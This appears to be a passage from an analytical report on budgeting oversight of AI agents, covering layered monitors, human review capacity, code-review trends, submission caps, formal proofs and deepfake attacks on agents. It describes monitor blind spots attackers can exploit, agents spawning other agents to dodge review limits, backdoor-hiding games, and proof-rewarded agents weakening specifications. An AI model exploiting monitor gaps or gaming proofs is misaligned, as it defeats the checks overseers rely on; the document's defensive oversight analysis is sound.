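The games are better evidence about which kinds of task favor the overseer than about how often a real monitor would fail. The models were following instructions to deceive, and a model that describes an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. More capable models won that game more often because their flawed programs were more likely to work, not because they hid the flaws better. The games also left out two advantages a real operator would have: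 access to the agent's activations and the power to pause it.

Giving the overseer a narrower task makes monitoring depend less on its ability. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model only extracts individual facts from the record of what an agent did, and a conventional logic program checks whether those facts break a rule. Ordinary model judges became less accurate at spotting deception as the agents grew larger, but the combined method stayed above 90%, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged an agent with 72 billion. The method needs rules precise enough for a program to apply. Such rules may be hard to write for the question auto mode most often got wrong, which was whether the user had really agreed.

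## Dividing an oversight budget for AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI report monitoring overheads of 1% and 20%. Other operators still have to decide how much to spend on monitoring their own agents and how to divide that money between programs and people.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, such as running a command or sending a message, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Each action uses 1 cent of computing, so the agents cost $10,000 a day to run. The company checks them in three stages:

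- A cheap check examines every action and adds 1% to the agents' computing.
- A reasoning monitor examines whatever the cheap check flags. It costs 4 cents per action, four times the agent's own cost, which is the low end of Fayyazi and colleagues' range.
- People examine whatever the monitor doesn't clear. Each review takes five minutes and costs $5, and the reviewers are always right.

As in Anthropic's auto mode, the cheap check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones, while the two automated stages together flag 0.4% and miss 17%. These assumptions favor the cheap check, because auto mode's first verdict comes from a language model that may well cost more than 1%.

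The two automated stages cost about $3,500 a day. The reviewers receive 4,083 actions, of which 83 are harmful, and cost $20,400. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time:

| | Harmful actions missed | Reviewer hours | Total cost | Cost per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 17 of 100 | 340 | $23,900 | $288 |
| 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | 170 of 1,000 | 402 | $27,700 | $33 |
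| 1 action in 100,000 is harmful | 1.7 of 10 | 334 | $23,500 | $2,840 |
| Final false positive rate of 1% | 17 of 100 | 840 | $53,900 | $650 |
| Final false positive rate of 0.04% | 17 of 100 | 40 | $5,900 | $71 |

If agents took ten times as many harmful actions, the reviewers' hours would rise by only 18%, because nearly everything the reviewers read would still be harmless. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would save 88% of the hours. Better-behaved agents therefore do less harm but save little review time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. If such a model cut harmful actions by 90%, the company in the example would still need 334 hours of review a day.

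More computing can save much of that time. Suppose a third monitor costs $1 for each of the 4,083 actions, 100 times what the agent's work on each one cost, and clears 90% of the harmless ones. It would cost about $4,100 and save $18,000 in reviews, though it would also clear some harmful actions by mistake.

The table's figures hold only if the company can find 43 reviewers. If it finds only ten, they can review 960 actions a day, or 24% of those flagged. If they pick actions at random, they catch about 20 harmful ones, and the number missed rises from 17 to 80. They would also make mistakes, since each would see 96 actions a day, about two of them harmful, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

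### What happened to code review

Software companies already have too few reviewers for what their agents produce. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year.

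| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by about two thirds. People were reviewing more code than before, but a much smaller share of the total.

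Cost is part of the reason. In April 2026, Claude Code usage averaged $856 per developer, or about $19 per pull request. If a careful review takes half an hour and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, the review costs $30, which is more than the AI's share of the cost of writing the code.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The result could mean that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that human review had never prevented many reversals. It comes from a single company that put no limit on AI spending.

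Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

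Automated review may not reduce the burden on the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who said that AI reviewers helped with speed and quality, but those who had adopted them did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt such tools, which would hide a benefit. Some companies have stopped human review altogether. The software company StrongDM, for example, forbids it in its instructions to agents.

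He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go in without a person reading them. Otherwise, whether a change gets read depends on who happens to be busy.

### Rationing submissions

An organization that can't add reviewers can limit how many submissions it accepts. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, one for every four or five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

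Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

A cap like this can't do much to limit total submissions. It affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and the total can still grow if more people submit one or two each. The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies to the person who uploads the paper. Large collaborations can have different co-authors take turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the cap began.

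Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a cap, arguing that it limits published science to what moderators have time for, when AI lets people do genuine research much faster. Two good papers use up as much of the allowance as two worthless ones. The objection is a strong one, but without a cap, a few prolific submitters can take up moderators' time and leave less for everyone else.

An operator could limit how many human reviews each agent may request, but an agent can often get around this limit by starting other agents. The limit should therefore apply to the person or department running the agents, who then has a reason to save requests for the cases that need human review.

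### Four rules for dividing attention

To compare ways of using the ten reviewers, suppose the million actions fall into three groups, and one action in 10,000 is harmful in each group. A sandbox is a sealed-off copy of a system where an agent can work without affecting the original.

| Actions | Number per day | Damage from one harmful action | Expected damage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a sandbox | 900,000 | $10 | $900 |
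| Changes to shared systems that staff can undo | 99,000 | $1,000 | $9,900 |
| Irreversible actions, such as payments | 1,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The next table shows how much of the $20,800 each rule averts with 960 five-minute reviews, assuming that a reviewed action has no effect until its review is over.

| Rule | What the reviewers read | Damage averted per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage: the same monitoring for every action, with flags reviewed in order of arrival | 24% of all flags | $4,060 |
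| Spending by possible harm: the same flags, with the most dangerous group first | All 408 flags outside the sandbox and 15% of those inside | $16,630 |
| Random deep audits | 0.1% of all actions | $20 |
| Approval before irreversible actions | 96% of irreversible actions | $9,600 |

**A fixed percentage of the agents' computing** makes more sense as a minimum than as a budget. It is easy to verify and difficult to cut quietly before a deadline, but computing is a poor measure of danger. A long mathematical calculation can use thousands of times as much computing as a bank transfer. The rule also reduces oversight whenever agents become cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor on typical workloads, according to Anthropic. A company that switched to it and kept monitoring at 10% of the agents' computing would spend 40% less on checking the same work. A percentage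 of computing also doesn't pay for any reviewers.

**Spending by possible harm** works best here because reviewers check the flags where a review prevents the most damage. Reviewing a flag prevents an average of about $2,000 of damage for an irreversible action, about $20 for a shared system, and 20 cents for the sandbox. Each review costs $5, so reviewing sandbox flags loses money. The company could block flagged sandbox actions automatically and let the agents find another way. Reviewing only the other 408 flags would take 34 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review every flag.

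The same reasoning applies to computing. Running the reasoning monitor on all million actions would cost another $36,600 a day and catch about six more harmful ones, at over $6,000 each. Running it on all 1,000 irreversible actions costs $40. Where the possible harm is large, an operator can also accept more false alarms. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, while it worked on reducing false positives.

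This rule fails when the estimates of harm are wrong. If agents routinely copy code from the sandbox into live systems, a harmful action in the sandbox might cause $1,000 of damage instead of $10. The expected damage there would be $90,000 a day, more than four times the original total for all three groups, and the reviewers would be ignoring most of it. Harm can also build up over many steps that each look minor, as in the spread-out tasks that Pramod and colleagues tested. The operator therefore has to rate whole tasks as well as individual actions.

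**Approval before irreversible actions** is the only one of the four rules that works without a good monitor. In the example it takes 83 hours a day, slightly more than the ten reviewers have. If the reasoning monitor has already cleared an action, human review costs $5 and prevents only about $1.70 of damage on average. The review would pay for itself only if a harmful action cost more than about $290,000, or if the monitor were much worse than assumed.

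Approval fails when people approve actions out of habit. It also depends on which actions are listed as irreversible. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but if the agent then includes the contents in a message, nobody can undo the leak. Making an action reversible often takes less work than approving it. An agent can save a copy of a file before deleting it, and a bank can hold a payment for an hour.

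**Random deep audits** catch almost nothing in the example, but they can reveal what the monitors miss. Relying on a cheap monitor is dangerous because no later stage checks what it clears. Suppose an attacker finds a type of request that the cheap monitor always passes and uses it for 1,000 harmful actions a day. The number missed rises from 17 to over 1,000, while the alerts, costs and reviewers' workload stay the same. Google's simple probe had such a blind spot for long requests.

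If the company spends a tenth of its reviewers' time on random audits, it examines 96 actions a day and can expect to find one of these about every ten days. That is slow, but the other rules might never find one. Random audits can't measure rare failures, though. In the original example, the cheap check wrongly clears fewer than seven of the more than 900,000 actions. To estimate that rate, the company would do better to insert a few hundred harmful test actions and count how many the monitors catch.

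A sensible budget based on these rules would run the cheap check on everything, use the reasoning monitor on all irreversible actions and anything else the cheap check flags, and have people review the flagged actions that could do the most damage. It would also reserve a small share of their time for audits.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

Reviewers spend most of their time confirming that harmless actions are harmless. The agent could do some of that work by supplying evidence with its result. This helps only if a program can check the evidence without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

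A machine-checked proof comes closest to the ideal. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The agent writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, in a language such as Lean. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Finding the proof may take enormous amounts of computing, but the producer does that computing.

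Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A person reading one line per second would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read them all.

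EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, small programs that feed test data to a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, each should exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs describe the programs running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They don't rule out every bug, since a library could meet all these conditions and still return wrong answers.

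*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains two ways a valid proof can mislead. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are concrete.

A formal description of a program may not match the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

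The specification may also differ from what people meant. One AI system had to formalize a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Any conclusion follows from a condition that can never hold, so the false statement became provable. An agent that is rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way.

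Verified code can also have bugs in the parts its proofs don't cover, so a buyer needs to know exactly which parts have proofs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays a test that ran a proved program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the proved code, but two bugs elsewhere. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a maker of verified software. Symbolic Software says Cryspen accused it of bad faith.

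Proofs reduce human review but don't eliminate it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that the main human bottleneck was the "trusted base", the definitions and theorem statements that people have to check against what they intended. Most of the effort went into making Claude's definitions easy to read. Proofs save a lot of human review when a short specification covers a long program, or when thousands of actions share one specification. For example, a rule that an agent may never send data outside the company needs careful review only once, and a program can then apply it to every action.

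Many of the tasks that agents perform cannot be proved correct in this way, because their correctness depends on facts or wishes that no specification contains. A proof can establish that a payment program transfers exactly the amount in the instruction, but not that the supplier exists or that the manager gave the instruction. Nor can a proof show that a photograph is authentic, that a summary is fair or that a user would have agreed to a deletion.

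Weaker evidence can still save time on such tasks. An agent that summarizes a contract can quote the passage behind each statement, so a reviewer reads ten sentences instead of 50 pages. This check exposes invented passages but not omitted ones. An agent that pays an invoice can attach the supplier's signed order, which a program can verify in a fraction of a second.

### Agents that have to judge voices and images

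Some agents receive instructions or information as sound and pictures, so synthetic media can deceive them directly. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks on agents that control physical equipment, such as power grids, vehicles and robots. An attacker can use a cloned voice to pose as an authorized operator, a fake video feed to hide an intruder, or forged sensor readings to mask a real fault.

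The time available for a decision limits which checks are possible. Recordings often contain a faint trace of the electric grid's frequency, which varies slightly from moment to moment. A program can compare this trace with the grid's records to confirm the time of the recording, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. A protective switch in a power grid works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, so it would complete at least 3,750 cycles before the check finished. Hatami and colleagues conclude that this method is too slow for the switch's control loop, though it could authenticate an operator's spoken command.

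For a small device such as a home assistant, the division could look like this:

| What the voice or image would set off | On the device | On a server | Through another channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless, such as playing music | No check | No check | No confirmation |
| A modest loss, such as a grocery order | Light detector | Larger detector, for flagged clips | Confirmation if doubt remains |
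| A serious loss, such as a payment or an unlocked door | Light detector, as a warning only | Optional | Confirmation every time |
| An emergency response within milliseconds | Comparison with other sensors | Too slow | Too slow |

Suppose the assistant receives 50 spoken commands a day and checks all of them with a detector as accurate as Pascu and colleagues' browser plug-in. At an error rate of 8.4%, it would wrongly flag about four a day, enough to annoy the owner. A five-second clip is only about 160 kilobytes, so the device can easily send flagged commands to a server. If the server clears 90% of the false alarms, about three a week remain. Checking only commands that could cause a loss would reduce the number further.

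Sending clips to a server adds a delay, and the owner may not want private recordings to leave the house. The server also can't catch a fake that the light detector passed. The device should therefore never rely on a detector's score to pay money or unlock a door. The owner would instead confirm each such command with a tap on their phone, whatever the voice sounded like, much as a bank calls a customer back to confirm a request. At two such commands a day, that would mean two taps.

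Hatami and colleagues likewise argue that detection alone should not decide what a safety-critical system does. They favor evidence of where a signal came from and whether it is physically plausible. If a camera shows a fire, for example, the temperature in the room should be rising. An attacker would then have to forge several kinds of signal at once. Comparing the signals takes very little computing, so even a small device can do it.

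Asking a person for confirmation does not fully solve the problem either, because the person may see the same fake. Hatami and colleagues warn that attackers can use deepfakes as evidence to persuade a human operator to approve a dangerous action. The request for approval should therefore state what the agent is about to do, such as "unlock the back door", and not rely on the picture or voice that prompted it. If the device can't reach its owner, it can still carry out commands that are easy to undo and hold the rest until it reaches them.
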